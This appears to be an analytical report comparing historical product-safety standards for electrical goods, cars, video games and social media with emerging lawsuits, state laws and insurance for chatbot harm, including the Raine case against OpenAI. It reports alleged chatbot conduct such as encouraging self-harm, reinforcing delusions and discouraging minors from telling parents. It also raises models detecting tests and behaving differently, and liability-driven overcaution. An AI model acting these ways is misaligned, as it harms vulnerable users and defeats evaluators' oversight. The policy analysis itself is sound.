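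A common minimum standard required every manufacturer to pay for the same equipment, so a careful one no longer faced the disadvantage it had feared. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads, emergency medicine and laws against drink-driving also contributed. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, tried to isolate the effect of vehicle safety technology and estimated that it saved about 614,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

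Airbags took much longer to become standard. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s, then withdrew the option. The government ordered manufacturers to fit automatic protection, either airbags or belts that fastened themselves, but cancelled the order in 1981. State Farm, an insurer that paid for crash injuries, challenged the cancellation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the regulator had not justified it. A new rule began to take effect with the 1987 models. Chrysler's chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had long opposed airbags, but the company made them standard for drivers in its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them heavily. Congress then required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

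NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. Early versions also killed more than 290 people, many of them children, because they inflated with too much force for someone small or sitting too close. Regulators had to change the standard as evidence from real crashes came in.

Public ratings gave manufacturers a reason to exceed the legal minimum. In 1979, NHTSA began publishing results from frontal crashes at 35 miles per hour, five miles per hour faster than its compulsory test. Kahane later studied real head-on collisions between cars of similar weight and found that drivers of cars with good scores were 20% to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor ones. This comparison is more convincing than one between different accidents because two cars in the same collision face much the same crash. The risk to belted drivers also fell by about the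 same amount from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, and improved most soon after the ratings began. Other changes in car design could explain part of that fall.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, added a harder crash test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Only three of the first eleven models did well, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tried the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. It began rating passenger protection the next year. Manufacturers had improved the part of the car that determined the score, much as an AI developer might train a model to do well on a published benchmark.

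### Video games and the threat of a law

Researchers still disagree about whether violent video games harm children, but parents could not inspect a game without playing through it. In 1993, Sega let players of its home version of the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* turn on the blood with a code, while Nintendo removed the blood from its version. Sega's version sold much better, so Nintendo gave up its stricter standard and kept the blood in the sequel.

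The US Senate held hearings on violent games in December 1993. Senator Joseph Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission, but the industry could avoid this by setting up an acceptable rating system itself. Game publishers formed a trade association, which launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September 1994.

A publisher sends the Entertainment Software Rating Board a questionnaire and video of a game's most extreme content, and trained raters choose an age category. The rating and a short description, such as "Blood and Gore", go on the box. The board sees little of the game itself before rating it, so a publisher could hide content. In 2005, players found a disabled sex scene in the files of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board changed the game's rating from Mature to Adults Only, many shops stopped selling it, and the publisher had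 to produce a new version.

The board relies on other companies to enforce its ratings. Console makers do not license unrated games, and large retailers generally refuse to stock them. Both had reasons to avoid a law or a public scandal, and neither depended on any single game. Shops were slower to stop selling Mature games to children. The FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 to try to buy these games.

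| Year of the FTC's report | Teenagers who could buy a Mature-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2013 | 13% |

The FTC's published tests gave shops a reason to improve, because politicians could point to the failures. In 2013, the FTC's underage test shoppers were able to buy R-rated films on DVD 30% of the time. California tried to ban the sale of violent games to minors, but in 2011 the Supreme Court struck the law down as a violation of free speech. The industry kept its voluntary system even though the legal threat was now much weaker.

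Video game ratings were designed to describe violence, sex and language, and the industry's ratings board was slow to adapt them when publishers began charging players inside games. It added a label for in-game purchases in 2018 and one for purchases of random items, known as loot boxes, in 2020. The labels inform parents but do not restrict how publishers make these profitable sales. In 2022, Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million to settle FTC charges over children's privacy and designs that led players to make unwanted purchases.

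### Facebook's change to its feed

Facebook had no outside standard for how its software chose posts. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents, which the former employee Frances Haugen copied and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, showed that another reason for the change was that users had been commenting and posting less, which worried staff.

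Facebook gave each type of interaction a number of points. A like was worth one, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. To score a post, the software predicted how likely a user was to respond in each way, multiplied each probability by the points, and added the results. A holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a substantial comment would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 4% chance of a substantial comment would score 0.05 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.45. The insult would get fewer responses but almost three times the score, because reactions and comments earned more points than likes.

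Facebook's researchers warned that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content. Political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more attacks because those now reached more people. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread widely. Facebook removed it for health and political posts in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the removal to other posts if that meaningfully reduced interactions.

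In September 2020, Facebook stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts. According to documents reported by the *Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. Facebook had therefore kept a harmful rule for more than two years when it could have removed it with little loss of engagement. The same could be true of the weight OpenAI gives to users' approval ratings of ChatGPT, but nobody outside the company can tell how much engagement it would lose by reducing that weight.

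Facebook denied that its ranking had caused political division, which it said had begun long before 2018. Later evidence partly supports the denial. In an experiment published in 2023, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Those users spent much less time on the site and saw slightly less uncivil content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. An effect on attitudes might take longer than three months to appear, and the experiment could not test what would happen if politicians stopped tailoring their posts to the algorithm.

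Facebook also studied teenagers internally. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure referred to girls who already had such problems, and that many teenagers found Instagram helpful. State attorneys general later argued that the company, by then renamed Meta, designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite its own researchers' findings (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

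### The 2026 trials

More than 6,000 lawsuits over social media's effects on young people, some still pending, have been gathered into two large groups, one in California's state courts and one in federal court. Judges chose test cases from each group. The lawsuits focus on design features, such as endless feeds, and on what the companies told the public.

| Case | Result | Latest reported position |
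|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old woman, Los Angeles | $6 million against Meta and YouTube, March | Both companies are appealing |
| New Mexico | $375 million against Meta, March, and $567 million more in August | Meta disputes the verdict |
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky | About $27 million from four companies | Settled before trial |
| 47 states and several territories | Up to $17.1 billion from Meta, August | Settled during trial |
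| Alabama | At least $100 million from TikTok, September | Settled |
| Two teenagers, Los Angeles | Confidential | All four companies settled by 2 November |
| Next school-district test case, federal court | None yet | Trial still upcoming in mid-November |

The Los Angeles award was small for companies of this size, but Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* called it a symbolic victory for the thousands of young people still waiting for a trial. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube appealed in July, joining Meta.

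In New Mexico, the judge also ordered changes to the products. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) lists a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s (about three hours a day), compulsory warnings, and restrictions on AI chatbots. The chatbot restrictions mean that a social media case has already produced a behaviour standard for an AI product.

Since the first verdicts, the companies have preferred to settle. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, who thinks the companies have decent defences because a plaintiff can rarely show that a particular feature caused harm. But he says the argument is subtle and juries have little sympathy for these companies. Judges use test cases to find out how often plaintiffs would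 win and what their cases are worth, which they can't learn from a confidential settlement.

Meta's agreement with the states is the most detailed standard so far. According to News From The States, 47 states, the District of Columbia and a handful of territories joined. On the day the deal was announced, the federal judge approved it for the 29 states in the case before her, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

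The settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) requires Meta to give under-18s a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also stop notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and offer a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts. Within a year, it must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. OpenAI's age-prediction program has no comparable public target.

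Under the agreement, if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour, its night-time block will run from 10pm to 7am, and it will pay about $5 billion more. Meta evidently finds a strict rule easier to accept when teenagers cannot avoid it by moving to another app. Anthropic reasoned the same way about pausing development, but the states have written Meta's condition into a contract that a court can enforce.

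The guaranteed payments are large by the standards of consumer protection but modest for Meta. *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (Washington Examiner) gives a minimum of $12.1 billion over ten years. That averages $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta could lose more than this if teenagers make shorter visits and don't form habits that last into adulthood.

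Under Meta's settlement on teen social media use, an independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems and data, though its recommendations are mostly non-binding. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) adds that the agreement does not restrict infinite scroll. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), most obligations last ten years, courts can enforce them, and audit summaries will be public. Individuals and schools can still sue. The agreement does not set a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions.

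Of the four standards, only the one for social media came mainly from lawsuits over past harm.

| Product | Who bore the cost of harm | Who wrote the standard | What buyers could see | What made firms comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Households, neighbours and fire insurers | UL | A mark on the product | Insurers, retailers and building codes |
| Cars | People in crashes and their insurers | Federal regulator | Crash ratings, from 1979 | Law, recalls and competition for good ratings |
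| Video games | Children and parents, if there was harm | Industry rating board | An age rating on the box | Console makers, retailers and the threat of a law |
| Social media | Young users, families and schools | The companies, then courts and states | Very little | Lawsuits and court orders |

### How far AI products differ

A toaster that passes a test today will be the same next year, but an AI developer can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight. GPT-5's API version changed so much in 2025 that a rating from August would have misled buyers by October. Standards bodies have dealt with milder versions of this problem. UL inspects production after it tests a sample, and the ESRB changed the rating of *San Andreas* after its release. Chatbots are easier to retest than cars, because a tester can send a chatbot thousands of questions in a night at little cost, whereas a crash test destroys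 the car. A rating could therefore carry a date and expire unless the chatbot passed again after each major update.

AI developers often run the only tests of their own products before launch. Car makers also certify their own cars, and game publishers choose the footage that the ESRB sees. But car makers and game publishers have more reason to be honest than AI developers do, because others can check their products after release and penalize them. NHTSA can order a recall, and retailers can stop selling a game. Outside researchers can test a public chatbot through ordinary accounts, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT for Teens, but a poor result does not oblige OpenAI to withdraw the product.

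Independent tests could also mislead if a model detected them and behaved differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran cleanly during them, but polluted far more on the road. Researchers found the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions in normal driving. Testers of AI products would likewise need realistic conversations that the developer had not seen.

Harm from a chatbot is usually harder to trace than harm from a faulty brake. The US government has recorded every fatal road crash since 1975, which made it possible to check whether crash ratings predicted deaths. No public record covers serious harm from chatbots as completely, and a person's distress may have many causes. Courts face the same difficulty with social media. Chatbot conversations leave a transcript, so a family may be able to read exactly what a chatbot told their child before a death,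 while a scrolling history reveals much less about what affected someone. However, a transcript does not show what would have happened without the conversation.

One model can help with a tax form, a love poem and a fight with a sister, so no single test can establish that it is safe. UL wrote separate standards for separate electrical products rather than one for electricity in general, and it used a different mark for components that manufacturers build into other products. Tests for AI could be divided similarly, with one set for the underlying model, perhaps covering security and whether it helps with weapons, and another for AI companions aimed at teenagers.

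Electrical fires and crash deaths are easy to recognise as harm, but people disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss sex or how firmly it should contradict a user. Video game ratings avoided some disagreement of this kind by describing content and letting parents decide. Researchers have already measured how often chatbots abandon correct answers under pressure and how often they try to stop users from leaving, and a label could show both.

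AI products most lack a powerful buyer or gatekeeper that demands good test results. Apple and Google could require a test before they list a companion app, as console makers require an age rating, though Google also sells its own chatbot. Large business customers can refuse an unreliable model, but they have little reason to test how it treats a lonely teenager. Insurers have not yet settled how to treat AI, and they lack the long record of claims that guides fire and car insurance. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes how lawyers have begun to use the strategy of the social media cases against chatbot companies.

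## Lawsuits, state laws and insurance for chatbot harm

Liability makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on its users or on strangers. Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot developer $4 million a year and prevent serious injuries causing $10 million of harm. The safeguard is worth having, but if victims win full compensation in only 30% of cases, the developer saves $3 million on average and loses money by adding it. At 60%, the developer saves $6 million and comes out ahead. Courts can partly make up for victims who never sue by awarding punitive damages, on top of compensation, to those who do.

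Nobody can yet reliably estimate victims' chances of winning lawsuits against chatbot companies, because early rulings mostly decided whether cases could go ahead, and Character.AI and Google settled the best-known case.

### The Raine family's case

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They rely partly on strict product liability, under which a company pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. One test for a defect, described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The parents also claim negligence, which depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

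Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. If these figures are right, the company could detect the danger but had not set up its detection system to end the conversation or alert a person.

In October 2025, the family amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of recklessness. Their lawyers' summary, *News Alert* (2025), compares three versions of OpenAI's rules for its models.

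| Version | What the model should do when a user talks about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example by saying that it can't answer |
| May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch | Not "change or quit the conversation", and not encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025, two months before Adam's death | Stay in the conversation, "take care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm |

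Anyone can check the wording in documents that OpenAI published, but the company's motive is harder to establish. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The 2024 change is defensible, though, because a flat refusal can leave a desperate person alone, and volunteers on a crisis line don't hang up on callers. The 2025 change is harder to defend if, as the lawyers say, it weakened the ban on encouraging self-harm.

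The lawyers add that OpenAI still had a list of strictly forbidden content in 2025, which covered copyright violations but no longer suicide. Copyright owners sue often and can prove their losses. A company that ranked its rules by legal cost might well have produced such a list, though the lawyers' summary does not show that OpenAI ranked its rules this way.

Adam went from sending a few dozen messages a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. His parents' lawyers attribute these increases to the February change, but they might also have happened if his condition was getting worse for other reasons.

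The family also alleges that Sam Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times (2025)). Florida later made the same allegation, adding that OpenAI replaced months of tests with one week. The state cites an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team that the process was "squeezed". That team tests for catastrophic risks, so more time might not have revealed how GPT-4o would talk to a suicidal teenager. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and OpenAI's failure to correct the model in that time may be the more serious charge.

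OpenAI calls the death a tragedy but denies that ChatGPT caused it. In a court filing described by Claims Journal (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Neither point settles the case, because a chatbot can repeatedly give good advice and still do harm in other replies, and it can make an existing illness worse. The court would have to decide whether Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently.

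### Other private suits

In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Stan reported that by June more than 20 lawsuits were pending against the company. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family says he had no history of mental health problems. If the family is right, OpenAI can't cite earlier risk factors in its defence, the way it did in the Raine case.

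Some of the victims never used ChatGPT. One federal case concerns a man with delusions who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case or pause it for a related one in state court. In April 2026 the judge let the federal case continue, accusing the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" (Courthouse News). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These cases matter for behaviour standards because victims who are not customers cannot put pressure on a developer by cancelling a subscription. If courts reject such claims, developers will have little financial reason to take this kind of harm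 into account.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and named Altman personally as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) claims negligence and public nuisance, but relies heavily on the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave false and dangerous answers. It also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

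Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total penalty could depend on how a court counts violations. The state says that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. One violation for each of 20,000 children would cost OpenAI up to $200 million, while one for each of two million users would cost up to $20 billion.

These are allegations, and much of the complaint's material on Altman comes from press articles. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reports OpenAI's reply that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved in the cases to seek real-world support. The company also pointed to its age prediction, parental tools and ban on advertising aimed at children.

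Condon's article covers a separate investigation, in which several states subpoenaed OpenAI for information days after it filed documents for a share listing. A company about to sell shares has a particular reason to settle quickly, because buyers dislike a penalty they can't estimate.

The attorneys general of eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but have the same lawyers and use long identical passages. The complaints are therefore weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be.

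The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports their claims that it gave dangerous medical guidance, encouraged self-harm or violence, and reinforced delusions. Arizona also says ChatGPT encouraged minors to reveal personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. OpenAI says it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them. No court had ruled on the accusations when the states filed them.

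A developer can avoid deception claims by making its chatbot safer or by promising less. If courts punish a company for advertising safety tests that it rushed, its lawyers may advise it to stop describing the tests. Product liability doesn't have this weakness, because it applies whatever the company said about the product.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Chatbot companies' two main arguments for having these cases dismissed early are that a chatbot is a service, so product liability does not apply, and that the law protects what it writes.

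The most important early ruling came in May 2025, in the case over Sewell Setzer's death. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over alleged defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). A missing age check fits this test easily, but a chatbot's habit of agreeing with suicidal users is harder to classify, because it comes from the company's training but reaches the user only as words.

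Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, as quoted in the Daily Journal. She was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and it settled before a higher court could review her reasoning. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a software-based service. Whether it counts as a product was still undecided in the San Francisco cases in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

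Online platforms also have federal protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model writes the replies. Stan wrote that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, more cautiously reports that courts have mostly let cases proceed on design and duty of care without deciding whether Section 230 applies. This account is more convincing, since Conway postponed deciding whether to treat the defendants as publishers.

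OpenAI also won a case in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled in its favour over false statements ChatGPT had made about a man named Walters. The judge found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact. The court also treated OpenAI's extensive work to reduce invented answers as evidence that it had not been negligent. Under this reasoning, a company can strengthen its defence by improving its model, but also by adding a disclaimer, which costs almost nothing. A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes would also do little to help someone experiencing a delusion.

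### State chatbot laws

Legislatures can require precautions before an injury leads to a lawsuit. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Ten of those laws included specific rules for minors. President Trump had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, which helps explain why several states concentrated on children.

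New York passed the first such rules in 2025. It requires companies that run AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. California followed that year with SB 243. Companion chatbots there must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must not produce sexually explicit material for users known to be minors. They must also tell minors that the chatbot is not human and remind them to take a break every three hours. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

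Most of the later proposals also ban chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals, and many require companies to report safety figures or incidents. The proposals usually leave enforcement to state attorneys general, who often have few staff. JCOTS notes that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague and that no technical agency exists to clarify them.

Companies had already adopted some of these measures. OpenAI introduced break reminders and parental controls before California's governor signed SB 243. When the Raines sued, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and better handling of people in crisis. It is therefore hard to credit the state laws with these changes. But a law prevents a company from quietly dropping a feature when sales slow, and it applies to smaller companies that no family has sued. Covering smaller companies matters because teenagers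 may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns.

California's legislators changed SB 243 substantially at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and video games, and many of the advocacy groups that had supported the bill withdrew their endorsement. Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington later modelled proposals on SB 243, so successful lobbying in one state can affect several others. Some critics think the long lists of exemptions could leave mainstream chatbots outside the rules.

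OpenAI took a more direct part in a proposed California ballot measure on child safety. It and Common Sense Media had each drafted a measure, and they merged the two in January 2026. The joint version would have required age checks and independent audits and banned advertising aimed at children. OpenAI was already introducing age prediction and had promised not to advertise to minors, so the measure would probably have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor that did neither. The rules could still have helped children, and Common Sense Media could bargain for audits that OpenAI had not arranged on its own.

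Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, though the House had approved a bill with rules for minors similar to California's. The proposed GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions, and the SAFE BOTs Act would override state laws on the matters it covers.

Laws about what a chatbot may say could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content, for example by requiring an easy way to leave a chat and a default version that flatters less. It acknowledges there is little evidence yet that particular features cause harm across the population. A reminder every three hours may do nothing for the people most at risk, so JCOTS wants companies to report incidents and legislators to review the results.

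### What insurers will cover

Insurance can replace the uncertain cost of lawsuits with a yearly premium. If an insurer cuts a company's premium from $5 million to $3 million once an auditor has confirmed its safeguards, the safeguards pay for themselves as long as they cost less than $2 million a year. But an insurer that charges careful and careless companies the same premium weakens the incentive that liability created, because it pays for the careless company's accidents without charging that company more.

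Many insurers would prefer not to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. A business without cover has to pay for an AI accident itself, so it may demand a safer model or ask the developer to share the cost. A small business might go bankrupt, leaving the people harmed with little compensation.

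Other firms sell policies designed for AI. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a company's AI system and offers cover for losses if the system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for AI agents, tests products against it and arranges insurance for those that pass. Fire insurers once used UL's laboratory in a similar way. These policies mainly suit businesses worried about costly errors, such as an agent that leaks customer records. They are less useful for covering harm to a vulnerable user, such as a lonely teenager, a risk that is much harder to estimate.

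Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer", and potentially not even the whole industry, might have enough capacity to cover the harm. Insurers can pay for house fires because only a few houses burn each year, but one AI system used by thousands of companies could fail at all of them on the same day.

### Harms that liability misses

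Lawsuits are best suited to a serious injury with an identifiable victim and a record of what happened. Chatbots often leave such a record, but the victim also needs a solvent company to sue. Character.AI is bankrupt, so families with claims against it may have to share what is left with its other creditors.

Small harms spread across many people are harder to price. Suppose flattering advice costs each of 100 million users $3 a year in poor decisions. The losses total $300 million a year, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $3, and few users would know they had lost it. A class action, in which many people sue together, can make such small claims worth pursuing, but identifying the losses would still require evidence of what each person would have decided without the flattery. State attorneys general can sue without proving each user's loss, so their cases suit this sort of harm better, at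 least where a company made misleading claims.

With catastrophes, liability fails for a different reason, which is that a developer can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $1 billion. They would reject a safeguard that cost $2 billion a year, even if it removed the danger entirely. Their expected loss would be smaller still if the catastrophe also destroyed the courts that enforce liability.

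The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. This works only if smaller accidents happen first. Another model is the American nuclear industry, where every reactor operator must contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion if a serious accident exhausts the plant's own insurance. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, but it would cover only a tiny part of a $10 trillion loss.

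### Whether liability makes chatbots too cautious

A company held liable for the harm its chatbot causes must pay for that harm, but it earns only part of the chatbot's value to users. Suppose a feature that lets people talk through their grief is worth $10 million a year to users and causes $4 million of harm, for a net benefit to society of $6 million. If the developer earns only $2 million in subscriptions from the feature and must pay for all the harm, it will remove the feature. OpenAI's 2022 rule of refusing to discuss self-harm at all might be easy to defend in court but worse for many of the people who asked for help.

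Character.AI made a version of this argument in the Setzer case, in a court document reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The company compared its chatbots to music, films and video games, which people had also blamed for suicides, and said that damages would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. The comparison has some merit, since few people would want a novelist to pay whenever a reader came to harm. But a chatbot replies to a particular person, who may have just said that they want to die, whereas a novelist writes one text for everyone and cannot see the reader.

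The risk of excessive caution also depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care does not pay for every bad outcome, and Conway's focus on design does not extend liability to ideas. Competition also discourages excessive caution, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses customers.

Character.AI closed open-ended chat to all minors while it faced several lawsuits, which is some evidence of overcaution. But OpenAI announced in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued it, that it would relax its restrictions and allow erotic conversation for adults, so the threat of liability had evidently not yet made its managers timid. Researchers could check whether chatbots become more cautious after a major verdict by asking them the same ordinary questions about grief, medicines and low mood before and after it, and counting the refusals.
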